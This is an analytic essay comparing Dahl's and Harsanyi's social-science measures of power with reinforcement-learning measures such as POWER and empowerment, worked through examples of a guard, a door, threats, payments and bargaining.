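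Scope is difficult to compare even by itself. Dahl imagines that he can get his son to bathe every evening and brush his teeth, while a neighbour can get his own son to serve him breakfast in bed. Dahl controls more responses, but it isn't obvious that he has more power. The narrowest rule he considers would call one scope greater than another only if it contained every response in the other and at least one more. This rule resembles Tarsney's ranking of situations by the lotteries they offer, and it leaves most pairs unranked for the same reason. March had already pointed out in 1955 that to compare two people's influence, either one set of decisions must include the other or we need values that make different decisions comparable.

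A distribution of goals supplies such values. Suppose the first father can get his son to bathe, brush, do both or do neither, and that both fathers have complete control. If we draw a reward for each combination independently and uniformly, the first father has four options and a POWER of 4/5, while the neighbour has two options and a POWER of 2/3. But if we give all four combinations of bathing and brushing the same reward, the first father's POWER falls to 1/2, below the neighbour's.

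To compare the teacher with the President, suppose the rewards for the Senate's decision range from 0 to 1, and those for the student's reading range over a narrower interval of width s centred on 1/2. The teacher's POWER is then 1/2 + 0.98s/6, and the President's is still 1/2 + 0.3/6. The President has more POWER if s is below about 0.31, that is, if the book matters less than about three tenths as much as taxes. Whoever chooses the distribution of goals has to decide how much the book matters relative to taxes.

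The choice matters much less for a single response. If each reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1, for example, POWER becomes 1/2 + |M|/4, which still increases with |M|. POWER increases with |M| whenever we draw the two rewards independently from the same distribution and they are not always equal. The serious problem arises only when we compare different responses. In *Mathematical Foundations for Power Analysis*, a set of exploratory notes extending Dahl's measure, Culp also lists the lack of a principled way to compare scopes across domains as one of the measure's structural limits.

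The number of people who respond raises another difficulty. If a lecturer can completely control whether each of ten students attends, he can choose among 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and with independent uniform rewards his POWER is 1024/1025. Controlling a hundred students would barely raise it, because it is already close to 1. Empowerment rises from 10 bits to 100, which looks more sensible, but it gives everyone equal weight. Complete control over whether 49 undergraduates support federal aid to education gives 49 bits, the same as for 49 Senators, but Dahl doubts that anyone would regard getting the two groups' support as equivalent.

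Dahl concludes that researchers must decide what is comparable based on what they are studying, and that the usefulness of the results keeps this decision from being arbitrary. *power and luck* (2012), however, argues that even a conception of power offered as purely analytic is normatively loaded. The example of the President and the teacher gives this some support, since we have to judge how much taxes and books matter before the formula can rank the two by power.

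### Anticipated reactions and hidden influence

M compares what happens when A acts with what happens when he does not. Nagel (1968), in *Some questions about the concept of power*, objects that Dahl's conditions exclude influence through anticipated reactions. Suppose the guard is so afraid of dismissal that he opens the door as soon as he thinks A would like it open. The door then opens with probability 0.99 whether or not A threatens him. M is therefore 0 and POWER is 1/2, the same values as if A had no influence, even though A has so much influence over the guard that he doesn't need to threaten him.

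One reply is that we have applied M to the wrong action. The guard presumably fears A because of something A did earlier, such as dismissing the previous guard, and we could use M to compare what happens after that dismissal with what would have happened without it. This may work for A, but not for someone who inherits an office that people already fear and has done nothing yet.

A better solution is to ask what the guard would do if A wanted something different. According to Baldwin's *The Faces of Power Revisited*, Dahl himself moved in this direction in the 1976 edition of his textbook *Modern Political Analysis*, where he redefined influence so that A's preferences, rather than A's actions, change B's behaviour. He credited the revision to a 1975 book by Nagel, his former student. If the guard opens the door with probability 0.99 when A wants it open and 0.01 when A does not, the difference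 is 0.98 again. POWER cannot measure this without a similar revision, because it averages over many goals A might have but keeps the guard's response rule the same for all of them.

Nagel also argues that Dahl's conditions exclude influence through the manipulation of information, but this objection seems less damaging. If A gets the guard to open the door by falsely telling him that there is a fire, the lie is an action, and M measures its effect. Baldwin, in *Power and Social Exchange*, thinks that Dahl's concept covers even influence that B never notices, as when someone gets a person to take off a sweater by secretly controlling the temperature of the room. Withholding information is harder to describe as an action. But M is a difference between two courses of conduct, so counting silence as the action and speaking as its absence changes only M's sign. POWER needs no adjustment, because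 keeping silent is one of A's options.

Lukes objects that Dahl's 1957 definition is so broad that it includes accidental influence. Baldwin replies that to "get" someone to do something implies a purpose, as when a parent tells a son to get a haircut. Baldwin may be right about the sentence in which Dahl states his intuitive idea, but his point doesn't apply to the formula, because Dahl says that M is independent of what A intends.

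### Buying a loaf of bread

Dahl's definition may also count too much as power. In *Power and Social Exchange*, Baldwin considers a man who wants a shopkeeper to sell him a loaf of bread. The man could pull out a gun, beg on his knees or offer a million dollars, but he will probably do best to pay the listed price. If he does, the shopkeeper hands over a loaf that he would otherwise have kept. M is then close to 1, perhaps higher than in the threat case, so by Dahl's definition the customer has a great deal of power over the shopkeeper.

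Many people would find it absurd to call buying bread an exercise of power. The sociologist Peter Blau avoided this conclusion by defining power to exclude influence through rewards. He thought we should not confuse a customer who pays a jeweller for a diamond ring with a gangster who takes it at gunpoint. Baldwin accepts the conclusion and treats exchange as one kind of power relation. He says we can still tell the customer from the gangster because one relies on rewards and the other on punishments, which in Dahl's terms is a difference in the means of power, even if the amount is the same.

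Baldwin thinks that saying the gangster makes the jeweller act against his will obscures how the influence works, because what people are willing to do depends on what they get for it. Few professors would work eight hours a day on an assembly line for three dollars an hour, but few would refuse to do it for a million dollars an hour. A influences B by changing what B stands to gain or lose from each choice, whether A uses money or a gun.

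Baldwin's position is consistent, and it fits a wide definition of "power over" as an ability to affect what another agent chooses. The shopkeeper has the same kind of power over the customer, since offering the loaf gets the customer to hand over money he would otherwise have kept. M can therefore be high in both directions at once. However, the shopkeeper is better off for having met the customer, while the jeweller is worse off for having met the gangster. Neither M nor POWER reflects this important difference, because both depend on what B does and not on what he loses by doing it. Harsanyi later added this loss, among other things.

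### Power as the restriction of outcomes

In 1957, the same year as Dahl's paper, March published a definition closer to the option-based measures. In Riker's account of it, two people each choose from the same list of behaviours, and their choices together determine the outcome. One person has at least as much influence as the other if his choosing a given behaviour leaves a set of possible outcomes no larger than the set left when the other chooses it. For example, if a shop opens whenever its owner says so, whatever his assistant says, the owner has more influence over whether it opens, because only one outcome is possible once he says "open", while two are still possible when the assistant says it.

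March's concept of influence is an early option-based idea. Influence in this sense is high if few outcomes remain possible once the agent has chosen, whereas reachability is high if the agent could bring about many states. Control requires both, and empowerment combines them, because it is high only if the agent's choices could lead to many different outcomes and each choice leaves few possible.

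Riker compares five formal definitions of power, including March's and Dahl's. He distinguishes "ego-oriented" definitions, which concern a person's ability to affect outcomes, from "other-oriented" ones, which concern the ability to affect people. March's is close to the first kind and Dahl's to the second. In Riker's example, three people have equal chances of influencing an outcome but no chance of influencing one another. The Shapley–Shubik index, which measures a voter's power by how often they would cast the deciding vote, gives each of them 1/3, while Dahl's M is 0 for every pair.

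Riker thinks definitions of power should generally move towards outcomes. He takes the Shapley–Shubik index as his model but wants a definition that applies beyond committees and similar bodies. Definitions like Dahl's give a recipe for how A could manipulate B while other things stay fixed, but they don't fully explain why an outcome occurred. He accepts that a recipe is what we want if we ask how the President can control Congress.

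But zero seems right for power over other people in Riker's example, since none of the three can get another to do anything. Dahl's formula can also measure their influence on the outcome, since Dahl treats the whole Senate as the respondent when he measures a single Senator's power. Suppose the three decide by majority vote, and each member expects the other two to vote independently, with yes and no equally likely. A motion then passes with probability 3/4 if he votes for it and 1/4 if he votes against it, so his M is 1/2 over the committee's decision and 0 over each colleague's vote. His POWER is 1/2 + 1/12, or about 0.58, if his rewards depend only on whether the motion passes, compared with 1/2 if they depend only on how one colleague votes.

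## What is lost when the other agent is treated as part of the environment

We could calculate POWER for a guard, a Senate and a committee because we first reduced each of them to a few probabilities. The same reduction works in any Markov decision process that contains other agents. It is common in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error which actions bring reward, because it lets researchers use single-agent methods when several agents are present. But a measure of power that treats the guard as part of the environment leaves out some facts about him.

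### How the reduction works

Suppose the next state s′ depends on the current state s, A's action a and B's action b, with probabilities T(s′ | s, a, b). B's response rule π_B(b | s, a) gives the probability of each thing B might do. To find the probability of s′ given A's action alone, we multiply the probability of each of B's actions by the probability that it leads to s′, and add up the results:

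$$T_B(s'\mid s,a) = \sum_b \pi_B(b\mid s,a)\;T(s'\mid s,a,b)$$

In the threat case, the door opens only if the guard opens it. If A threatens him, the door opens with probability 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99. If A does not, it opens with probability 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01. T_B depends only on the state and A's action, so we can calculate any single-agent measure from it. POWER is 0.663, by the formula 1/2 + |M|/6, and empowerment is 0.92 bits. These numbers, and all those below for guards and doors, are new calculations from the published definitions and do not appear in the works cited.

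Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, states that the reduction is exact if every other agent follows a fixed policy. The remaining agent then faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and its optimal policy there is exactly a best response to the others. He assumes that the others act on the current state alone. A threat fits this assumption if we split it into two steps, where A's threat changes the state and the guard then acts on the new state.

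The other agents may also have memories. Suppose the guard gives way only at the third threat. The state must then include the number of threats so far, or the transition probabilities will be wrong. If A can't see that number, perhaps because an earlier visitor also made threats, A has to act without knowing the full state. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) likewise treats other agents' policies as a hidden part of the state.

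The reduction fails if the others are still learning. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that one agent's transition probabilities then keep changing even if the underlying environment does not. A guard who learns that A never carries out his threats will open the door less and less often, so a POWER of 0.663 would hold only for the guard's behaviour at one time.

A cruder approach treats other agents as noise. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) models each agent's actions as a signal to its own future state and everyone else's actions as interference. In one simulation, an elastic tendon linked two pendulums, and each agent could turn its own. When one agent was much stronger, it tended to hold its pendulum upright while the tendon restrained the weaker agent's pendulum. The stronger agent had high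 empowerment because it could control its pendulum's angle. Its effect on the weaker agent counted only as interference with that agent's control.

Interference in this model doesn't depend on what A does, so treating the guard's choice as interference would reduce A's empowerment over the door in the threat case from 0.92 bits to 0. A response rule at least captures the guard's reaction to A. Shah and colleagues think empowerment could in principle measure influence over others too, but leave this to future work.

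### A guard or a lock

In the machine case, a lock has the same probabilities as the guard, so T_B is the same, and so are POWER and empowerment. No measure calculated from T_B alone can distinguish control of a person from control of a device.

The problem remains even if we know a guard is present. In each of the following three arrangements, the door ends up as A wants it three times in four. In the first, the guard obeys A three times in four and the door always does what the guard intends. In the second, the guard always obeys but the door sticks or swings back one time in four. In the third, A works an unreliable lock and the guard never touches the door. POWER over the door is 7/12 in all three, but M over the guard's choice is 1/2 in the first, 1 in the second and 0 in the third. The sum over b combines the guard's reliability with the door's, and we can't recover either from the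 result.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a definition that could distinguish the guard from the lock. It defines an agent as a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm is an agent if it would change its prices on learning that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

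We can apply this test to the guard by changing how much he would lose if he were dismissed. Suppose he finds another job, so that he would lose only 1 by being dismissed instead of 10. He would still lose 2 by opening the door, so he now does better to refuse. The lock would work as before. To predict this difference in behavior, we need to know the guard's reasons as well as his response rule. So whether A faces a guard or a lock can matter even to someone who only wants to know whether A will still be able to open the door next year.

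Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes that agents learn of before choosing their policies from changes that come too late for them to adapt. A fixed response rule correctly describes how agents respond to the second kind. If the guard's new employer has written to him but the letter hasn't arrived, he will respond to A's threat as before.

Under their definition, a thermostat is not an agent by itself, because it would not adapt if the heater began to cool the room, though the thermostat together with its designers might be one. For the same reason, they don't generally count a policy that has stopped learning. This has the odd consequence that a guard whose response rule could never change would not be an agent, so we model the guard as a device when we hold its rule fixed.

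T_B leaves out something that matters for the clear cases, even if there is no sharp boundary between agents and devices. *Agents and Devices* (2018) makes the classification relative to an observer, depending on what the observer already knows and how efficiently they can apply each kind of explanation. It may be useful to describe a chess program either as wanting to win or as executing instructions. But the guard's response to news of another job doesn't depend on how we describe him.

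### A second way to open the door

In the second-route case, A can open the door or hold it shut himself, so he can set the probability that it opens anywhere from 0 to 1. The gap between the highest and lowest probabilities is 1, so POWER over the door is 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. Empowerment is 1 bit, the maximum for a door with two positions. The guard's obedience adds nothing to either measure, since both would be the same if he ignored A completely. M over the guard's choice is still 0.98.

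The guard's contribution to A's POWER depends on how well A can manage without him, even though the guard's fear of dismissal is the same in both cases. If A can't touch the door, the guard's obedience raises POWER from 0.5 to 0.663. If A can get the door into the position he wants four times in five without help, the guard's obedience raises POWER only from 0.6 to 0.663.

If we measure A's power over another agent by how much POWER A would lose if that agent stopped obeying, we can get zero even when A can do nothing alone. Suppose A can't touch the door, but either of two guards can open it, and both always obey A. A's POWER is 2/3. If one guard stops obeying and leaves the door alone, A can use the other, so POWER is still 2/3. If both stop, the door stays shut and POWER falls to 1/2. The measure therefore gives zero for each guard, though together they provide all of A's control. Similarly,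 a ruler with thousands of replaceable soldiers has a great deal of power over each of them, but this measure would give a figure near zero for every soldier.

### What the states record

In the seizure case, A can take the guard's savings, but the guard opens the door half the time whatever A does. If the states record only whether the door is open, A's POWER is 1/2, the same as in a dead end.

Suppose the states also record whether the guard still has his savings. There are now four possible results, and we draw a reward for each independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. Taking the savings gives A the average of two of these rewards, since the door is equally likely to be open or shut. Leaving them gives A the average of the other two. The two averages differ by 7/30 on average, and A gains half the difference by choosing the better one:

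$$\text{POWER} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{7}{30} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{7}{60} \approx 0.617$$

A can do the same things in both calculations. His POWER rises from 0.5 to 0.617 because we have recorded one more fact.

Recording more can also lower POWER. If the states record only the savings, A controls everything they record, and his POWER is 2/3. Adding the door, which he can't control, reduces it to 0.617. Also adding whether it is raining, if rain has a 50% chance whatever A does, reduces it to about 0.58. With independent rewards, how much A cares about the money varies at random with the door and the weather. These variations partly cancel out, so A has less to gain from choosing. Empowerment doesn't have this problem. It is 0 bits if we record only the door and 1 bit whenever we record the savings, whatever else we include.

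Empowerment still depends on whether someone chose to record the savings. Shah and colleagues give each agent a "sensor" that selects which parts of its future state it seeks to control. In their simulated flock, the sensor recorded an agent's own heading, and 125 agents that each maximised their own empowerment split into two streams moving in opposite directions. In an earlier model by Charlesworth and Matthew Turner, agents that kept as many views open as possible formed a flock facing one way. Shah and colleagues think the choice of sensor matters, but the two models also differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the difference in behaviour is due to the sensor.

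In *MDPs are not subjective*, Alexander Turner argues that the choice of states isn't arbitrary, because the agent's implementation and the dynamics of its task determine the model. If a robot's program distinguishes four situations, we should use four states. Turner had previously accepted the objection that we could change the results by dividing one state into many similar ones.

That may be enough for predicting what the robot will do, but it is less helpful for measuring power over the guard. Even if A's program doesn't distinguish a guard with savings from one without, A might still take the money and leave the guard just as poor as if it did. To measure what A can do to the guard, we need to record what matters to the guard, whether or not A's program represents it.

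Even then, POWER would be the same if the money had belonged to nobody and A had found it in the street. The states can include the guard's loss of his savings, but nothing in the calculation makes this loss bad for him.

### A guard who knows what A wants

POWER uses the same response rule for every goal that A might have, so it does not capture influence through anticipated reactions. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and colleagues apply their theory to the video game Pac-Man by treating the ghosts that chase the player as part of the dynamics, which stay fixed while the reward function varies. This is reasonable for ghosts that follow a program, but a person controlling them might notice that the player was heading for a particular corner and wait there.

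The guard may respond to what A wants as well as to what A does. Suppose three guards each have complete control of the door and ignore A's threats. The first finds out what A wants and provides it. The second opens or closes the door without regard to A. The third finds out what A wants and does the opposite.

Let A's rewards for the open and shut door be independent and uniform, as before. With the obliging guard, A gets the larger of the two rewards, which averages 2/3. With the indifferent guard, he gets 1/2 on average. With the hostile guard, he gets the smaller reward, which averages 1/3.

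To calculate POWER, we need a response rule. Suppose A in fact wants the door open. Whatever A does, the obliging guard then opens it and the hostile guard keeps it shut. A's action makes no difference with any of the three guards, so M is 0.

| How the guard behaves | POWER, with his response rule held fixed | What A gets on average over all goals |
|---|---|---|
| Finds out what A wants and provides it | 1/2 | 2/3 |
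| Takes no notice of A | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Finds out what A wants and does the opposite | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Empowerment is 0 bits for all three guards. Both measures therefore fail to distinguish a servant who anticipates A's wishes from an enemy who frustrates them. The obliging guard would have shut the door if A had wanted it shut, so A isn't merely lucky.

The father whose son always does the opposite of what he asks can get his way by asking for what he doesn't want. A can't do this with the hostile guard, because the guard responds to what A wants rather than to what A asks for.

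We could let the response vary with A's goal by always assuming the worst. Garrido-Merchán describes such a method from control theory, in which an agent knows only a range of possible transition probabilities and plans for the least favourable ones. In his example, one action leads to a good outcome worth 10 with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, and another with a probability of exactly 0.7. A cautious agent compares their worst-case expected values, 6 and 7, and takes the second action. This is equivalent to playing against an opponent who sees the agent's action and then picks the probabilities that are worst for it.

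It also matters whether the opponent sees A's action before choosing his own. Suppose A and a hostile guard each set a switch, and the door opens only if the switches match. If the guard sees A's switch first, he can always produce the result A likes less, and A gets 1/3 on average. If the guard can't see it, A can set the switch by tossing a coin, which gives an even chance of either result and an average of 1/2.

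But planning for the worst means treating everyone as an enemy, which would be a mistake with the obliging guard. Most people's goals partly agree and partly conflict with A's. To model them, we would need to work out how they would respond to each of A's goals, for example in a Nash equilibrium.

### What a richer description can repair

The best defence of the reduction is that it measures what an agent can bring about, not the agent's power over others. Tarsney's ranking, for instance, depends only on which lotteries an agent can bring about. If the outcomes concern only the door, a guard and a lock with the same probabilities give A the same lotteries. If A has a second way of opening the door, he doesn't need the guard. Someone who wanted to stop A from opening it would then gain nothing by freeing the guard from A's influence, and A's POWER is correctly no higher because of that influence.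 Holding the response rule fixed is also reasonable if the others can't know A's goals, as when a driver joins a stream of traffic.

I think this defence works for predicting what A can bring about, as long as the response rule is stable. Whether it also works for measuring A's power over the guard depends on how far a more detailed list of outcomes could make up for what T_B omits.

It can repair the seizure case, once someone has decided that the savings matter. It can also partly repair the second-route case. Suppose the states record whether the guard opened the door, A opened it, or it stayed shut. A can open the door or leave it shut by himself, but he needs the guard to obey for the guard to open it. His POWER is about 0.749 if the guard obeys as in the threat case, and 0.667 if the guard never opens the door.

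But this assumes that A's goals depend on who opens the door as much as on whether it opens. If A doesn't care who opens it, the two open states should have the same reward. POWER then returns to 2/3, and the guard's obedience again adds nothing to A's POWER.

More detail does not distinguish the guard from the lock. If we replace the guard with the lock again and record whether "the lock opened the door", POWER is still 0.749. Labeling one state "a person did this" and another "a machine did this" does not change POWER, because the labels do not affect the probabilities and rewards it depends on.

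The guard's response stays fixed even if A's goal is included in the state, because POWER averages over reward functions while holding the state constant. If the state records that A wants the door open, the obliging guard will open it even for the half of the reward functions under which A would prefer it shut, and POWER will still be 1/2. The recorded goal would have to change with the reward function, which requires a new definition of POWER rather than a more detailed description of the environment.

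The reduction also holds the guard's goals fixed. His goals affect his response rule, but only the resulting probabilities enter T_B. One guard might lose 10 if dismissed and another 1,000, and both might open the door 99 times in 100 when A threatens them. A's POWER is the same with either guard, although the second would lose a hundred times as much by refusing.

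## Harsanyi's costs and strength of power

In *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two‐person bargaining* (1962), the economist John Harsanyi argues that an adequate measure of A's power over B must include both parties' *opportunity costs* as well as the changes that A can cause in B's behaviour. A party's opportunity cost is what it gives up by choosing one course over another.

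The *cost of power* is what A loses by acquiring or using his power over B. The *strength of power* is what B loses by not complying. In the threat case, the cost of power is 0, because A loses nothing by making the threat, and its strength is 10, because the guard loses 10 if A dismisses him. These two quantities join the base, means, scope and amount in Dahl's fuller statement of a power relation.

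One reason to include costs is that people often want to know what A could sensibly do. Baldwin cites Harsanyi's remark that social scientists use the concept of power largely to describe the policies open to A. If one president can pass a bill with a telephone call and another can pass it only by abandoning the rest of his programme, the first has options that the second lacks, even though M could be the same for both.

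Strength applies to rewards as well as punishments. If A promises the guard 10 for opening the door, the guard gives up 10 by refusing, just as he does under threat of dismissal. So strength does not distinguish Blau's customer from his gangster. To distinguish them, we have to compare B's position with what it would have been without A. If the guard opens the door, he ends up 8 better off under the promise and 2 worse off under the threat.

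Even this comparison depends on what B has come to expect. Baldwin suggests that a mugging is over too quickly for the victim to get used to the idea that he may die, so the offer to spare his life doesn't seem generous. Hostages in a long hijacking do have time to get used to it, and some have thanked their captors for letting them live.

B can also face a cost that doesn't depend on whether he complies with a demand. For example, A might turn off the heating in the guard's hut, so that the guard opens the door to let in warm air from the hall. A has demanded nothing, but the guard is now less comfortable if he keeps the door shut. According to Baldwin, Harsanyi gave extra attention to such cases because other writers often overlooked them.

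### What A pays

We can include A's cost in attainable value. Suppose the guard always opens the door if A pays and otherwise keeps it shut, so M is 1. A pays c for each step the door is open. Before the payment, his reward per step is u if the door is open and v if it is shut, and we draw u and v independently and uniformly from 0 to 1.

A will pay only if he prefers the open door by more than c. If we write D for u − v, he then gains D − c, and otherwise he gains nothing. Positive values of D have a probability density of 1 − D, so his average gain over all goals is

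$$\int_c^1 (D-c)(1-D)\,dD = \frac{(1-c)^3}{6}$$

and therefore

$$\text{POWER} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{(1-c)^3}{6}$$

This calculation and the others about guards below are new, not Harsanyi's. POWER is 0.667 if opening the door is free, 0.570 if it costs 0.25, and 0.521 if it costs 0.5. It falls quickly because a higher cost reduces both the number of goals worth the cost and the gain from each. At a cost of 0.5, opening the door is worthwhile to A for only one goal in eight. M remains 1 throughout.

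It also matters when A has to pay. He pays for a promise when it works and for a threat when it fails. Suppose the guard responds to both with the probabilities of the threat case. A promise costs A 0.5 per step if the guard opens the door, and a threat costs A 0.5 per step if the guard refuses and A has to replace him. The promise then has an expected cost of 0.495, and the threat an expected cost of 0.005. When M is below 1, the formula becomes

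$$\text{POWER} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{(M-c)^3}{6M^2}$$

where c is the expected cost and is no greater than M. POWER is 0.520 with the promise and 0.661 with the threat, although M is 0.98 for both. If the guard also values the reward and the job equally, the two methods have the same strength and differ only in what they cost A.

Once we allow for costs, we need to describe A's control over B with a schedule that gives the effect A can have at each level of cost, rather than with a single number. Baldwin takes a similar idea from the sociologists Talcott Parsons and Neil Smelser, who thought that the logic of supply and demand applied to rewards and punishments in all social interaction.

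Two different schedules can give the same POWER. The guard who always opens the door for 0.5 never opens it for less. A second guard opens it for any payment above what opening costs him, and A knows only that this cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An offer of w then succeeds with probability w. If A prefers the open door by D, A's best offer is D/2, which gives an average gain of D²/4. Over all goals, A's POWER is 1/2 + 1/48, or 0.521, the same as with the first guard. But if A can spend only 0.3, he cannot get the first guard to open the door, while he has a 0.3 chance with the second.

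### Whose power do A's costs reflect?

Nagel sees pitfalls in how Harsanyi formulated the costs of power. In Baldwin's account of the argument, A often has to reward, threaten or monitor B because B is reluctant. B's reluctance therefore changes what A does, which suggests that B has some power over A. If so, the same actions are both a cost of A's power and an effect of B's power.

Baldwin uses this to question two examples that the political scientist Harry Eckstein thought clearly one-sided. A slow driver can make everyone behind him late, but only by risking being late himself. A criminal can control his victim, but he has to commit a crime to do it. Baldwin also mentions Booker T. Washington's remark, quoted by Deutsch, that white Southerners could keep Black Southerners in the ditch only by staying there with them.

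But it seems too quick to infer power from every cost. A stiff lock makes A push harder but has no power over A. Nagel himself retreated from this inference in 1975, arguing that a weaker party's effects on a stronger one need not result from what the weaker party wants. Baldwin replies that they sometimes do. A guard who holds out for more money because he wants A to pay it has some power over A, while a guard whose bad back makes the door painful to open may impose the same cost on A without having that power.

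### What the guard stands to lose

POWER does not include B's cost, so it stays at 0.663 if the guard responds to a penalty of 1,000 as he did to a penalty of 10. But he errs one time in a hundred, so the larger penalty raises his expected loss under threat from 2.08 to 11.98.

The penalty affects POWER only if it changes what the guard does. Suppose opening the door starts to cost him 50, perhaps because thieves are waiting outside. He would now accept a penalty of 10 rather than open it, but he would still open it to avoid a penalty of 1,000.

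| Guard's loss by opening | Penalty for refusing | What the guard tries to do under threat | M | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | Open | 0.98 | 0.663 |
| 2 | 1,000 | Open | 0.98 | 0.663 |
| 50 | 10 | Refuse | 0 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 1,000 | Open | 0.98 | 0.663 |

The response rule in the first two rows is not enough to predict the difference between the last two. Strength measures how much the guard's circumstances could change before A lost control of him.

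The size of the penalty A can impose also determines what else he could make a guard do. Suppose the guard makes no errors and A can demand one service from him, either opening the door (which costs the guard 2), working all night (5) or helping with a robbery (50). A penalty of 10 is enough for the first two, and 1,000 is enough for all three. A can also demand nothing, so he has three options with the smaller penalty and four with the larger. If we draw a reward for each option independently and uniformly, A's POWER is 3/4 with the smaller penalty and 4/5 with the larger.

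So a longer list of B's possible actions can make POWER reflect some of the difference in strength. But once the penalty is large enough to secure every action on the list, raising it further doesn't change POWER, no matter how much more the guard would lose.

### Power as dependence

In the same year, Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, gave a definition close to strength. He defines A's power over B as the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome, and holds that it equals B's dependence on A:

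$$P_{ab} = D_{ba}$$

B's dependence on A increases with how much B cares about the goals that A can help or hinder, and decreases with how easily B can achieve them elsewhere. Emerson does not say exactly how the two combine, which he considers an empirical question.

The guard's loss of 10 depends partly on his alternatives. If his job is worth 30 to him and the next best job is worth 20, he loses 10 by being dismissed. An offer of another job worth 29 would cut that loss to 1 and end his reason to obey, without any change in A. Emerson compares the availability of alternatives to the economist's idea of opportunity cost, and gives an employee with other offers as an example.

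Emerson objects to treating power as an attribute of a person. Someone may dominate one person and be subservient to another, so he thinks saying that a person "has power" is empty unless we say over whom. This is a good objection to reading POWER as a measure of "power over" others, since each agent has a single value in each state. It is less convincing against measuring "power to", because we can ask how likely A is to get a door open without naming anyone A controls.

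If one party depends more on the other, Emerson expects the relation to be unstable, because the stronger party will be tempted to use his advantage. Four kinds of change can restore the balance. The guard can come to care less about his wages, or find other work. A can come to care more about something the guard provides, such as the guard's respect, or A can lose his alternatives, for instance if all the local guards agree not to replace a dismissed colleague.

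Emerson distinguishes these changes from *cost reduction*, in which the weaker party's values change so that obeying hurts less, though the party is no less dependent. He suggests that cost reduction may explain the submissive and "painless" loss of freedom among members of low castes.

Cost reduction creates a problem for Dahl's measure. Suppose the guard has opened the door under threat for so long that he has come to like opening it. He will now open it with probability 0.99 whether or not A threatens him, so M falls from 0.98 to 0. Yet he depends on A as much as before, because he would still lose 10 if A dismissed him, and A could still use that threat to make him work all night. A's past threats may be the reason he no longer minds obeying.

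### When both sides can apply pressure

So far, the guard has either obeyed or refused, but he might also bargain, or threaten A in return. Harsanyi develops a somewhat different, game-theoretical measure of strength for such bilateral situations.

The bargaining theory behind it goes back to the economist Frederik Zeuthen, who in 1930 analysed disputes between employers and workers. Suppose an open door is worth 10 to A and opening it costs the guard 2. A offers the guard 4, and the guard demands 7. A would gain 6 from his own offer and 3 from the guard's demand, so he would accept up to a 1/2 chance of no deal to hold out for his own terms. The guard would gain 5 from his demand and 2 from A's offer, so he would accept up to a 3/5 chance. In Zeuthen's theory, the party less willing to risk a breakdown makes the next concession, so A concedes here.

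In 1956, Harsanyi had shown that this process leads to the same agreement as a later theory by the mathematician John Nash. In Nash's theory, the parties settle on the agreement that maximises the product of their gains:

$$(u_A - d_A)(u_B - d_B)$$

Here u_A and u_B are what the two parties get from the agreement, and d_A and d_B are what they get without it. If A pays the guard t, the product is (10 − t)(t − 2). It is highest when t is 6, which gives each party a gain of 4.

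*The Probability to Reach an Agreement as a Foundation for Axiomatic Bargaining* (Bastianello and LiCalzi, 2019) interprets the product as the probability that both parties accept a proposal. If they accept independently, this is the product of their individual probabilities of accepting. Suppose each party's probability of accepting is its share of the total gain of 8. Both then accept a payment of 6 with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and a payment of 4 with probability 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16.

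Threats change the agreement even if nobody carries them out. If A will dismiss the guard unless they agree, the guard gets −10 without a deal, and the product becomes (10 − t)(t + 8). The payment falls from 6 to 1, which is less than it costs the guard to open the door. If the guard can also report A to the police, which would cost A 6, the payment rises to 4. In general, if a breakdown costs A an amount a and the guard an amount b, the payment is

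$$t = 6 + \frac{a-b}{2}$$

With a penalty of 1,000 and no counter-threat, t is −494, so the guard would open the door and pay A 494 if he had the money. Raising the penalty from 10 to 1,000 did not change what the guard did in the threat case, but when the parties bargain over money, every increase improves A's terms.

Nash's original theory took d_A and d_B as given. Rausser and Swinnen (2011), in *The Harsanyi Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, point out that in many real cases the parties choose their own threats, as in Nash's second model, published in 1953. In the example, A's best threat is the one with the largest b − a. If dismissing the guard would cost the guard 10 and A 4, the payment would be 3. If suspending him would cost the guard 8 and A nothing, the payment would be 2, so A should threaten suspension even though it is the weaker punishment. Both the cost and the strength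 of A's power affect what he can get, and here one unit of cost exactly offsets one unit of strength.

If both parties can inflict a loss of 10, the payment is 6 again, as if neither could threaten the other. Hobbes thought that equal and opposed powers cancel out, and Blau took mutual influence of equal strength to indicate a lack of power. Emerson disagrees, because two people who depend on each other equally may each have profound control over the other. Baldwin cites nuclear deterrence between the United States and the Soviet Union, which he would describe as two fairly successful attempts at influence rather than an absence of power.

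I think Emerson and Baldwin are right. If the guard lost his ability to retaliate, the payment would fall from 6 to 1, whereas nothing would change if neither party had been able to threaten the other in the first place. We cannot tell from the payment alone which of these situations they are in.

### More than two people

In a companion paper, *Measurement of social power in n‐person reciprocal power situations* (1962), Harsanyi extends the concepts of amount and strength of power to groups whose members all have some power over one another and over the group's policies. The amount of a person's power is roughly the probability that he can get the group to adopt policies he prefers. Its strength reflects the incentives he can give others to agree and, more generally, his bargaining position against them.

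The amount of power in this sense may include some luck, depending on what it means to be "able" to get a policy adopted. In the committee of three, each member gets his way three-quarters of the time, but someone with opinions and no vote would still get his way half the time.

Harsanyi defines strength using his own bargaining model for any number of people, and the resulting measure generalises the Shapley–Shubik index. That index applies the *Shapley value*, which is the average amount a person adds to a group when people join one at a time, taken over every possible order. With one guard, A and the guard can gain 8 together, and each has a Shapley value of 4. If a second guard could open the door equally well, A's value would rise to 5.33 and each guard's would be 1.33. A's POWER over the door would be the same with one obedient guard or two, but his bargaining position is better with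 two because he needs only one of them. This fits Emerson's claim that power depends on the alternatives.

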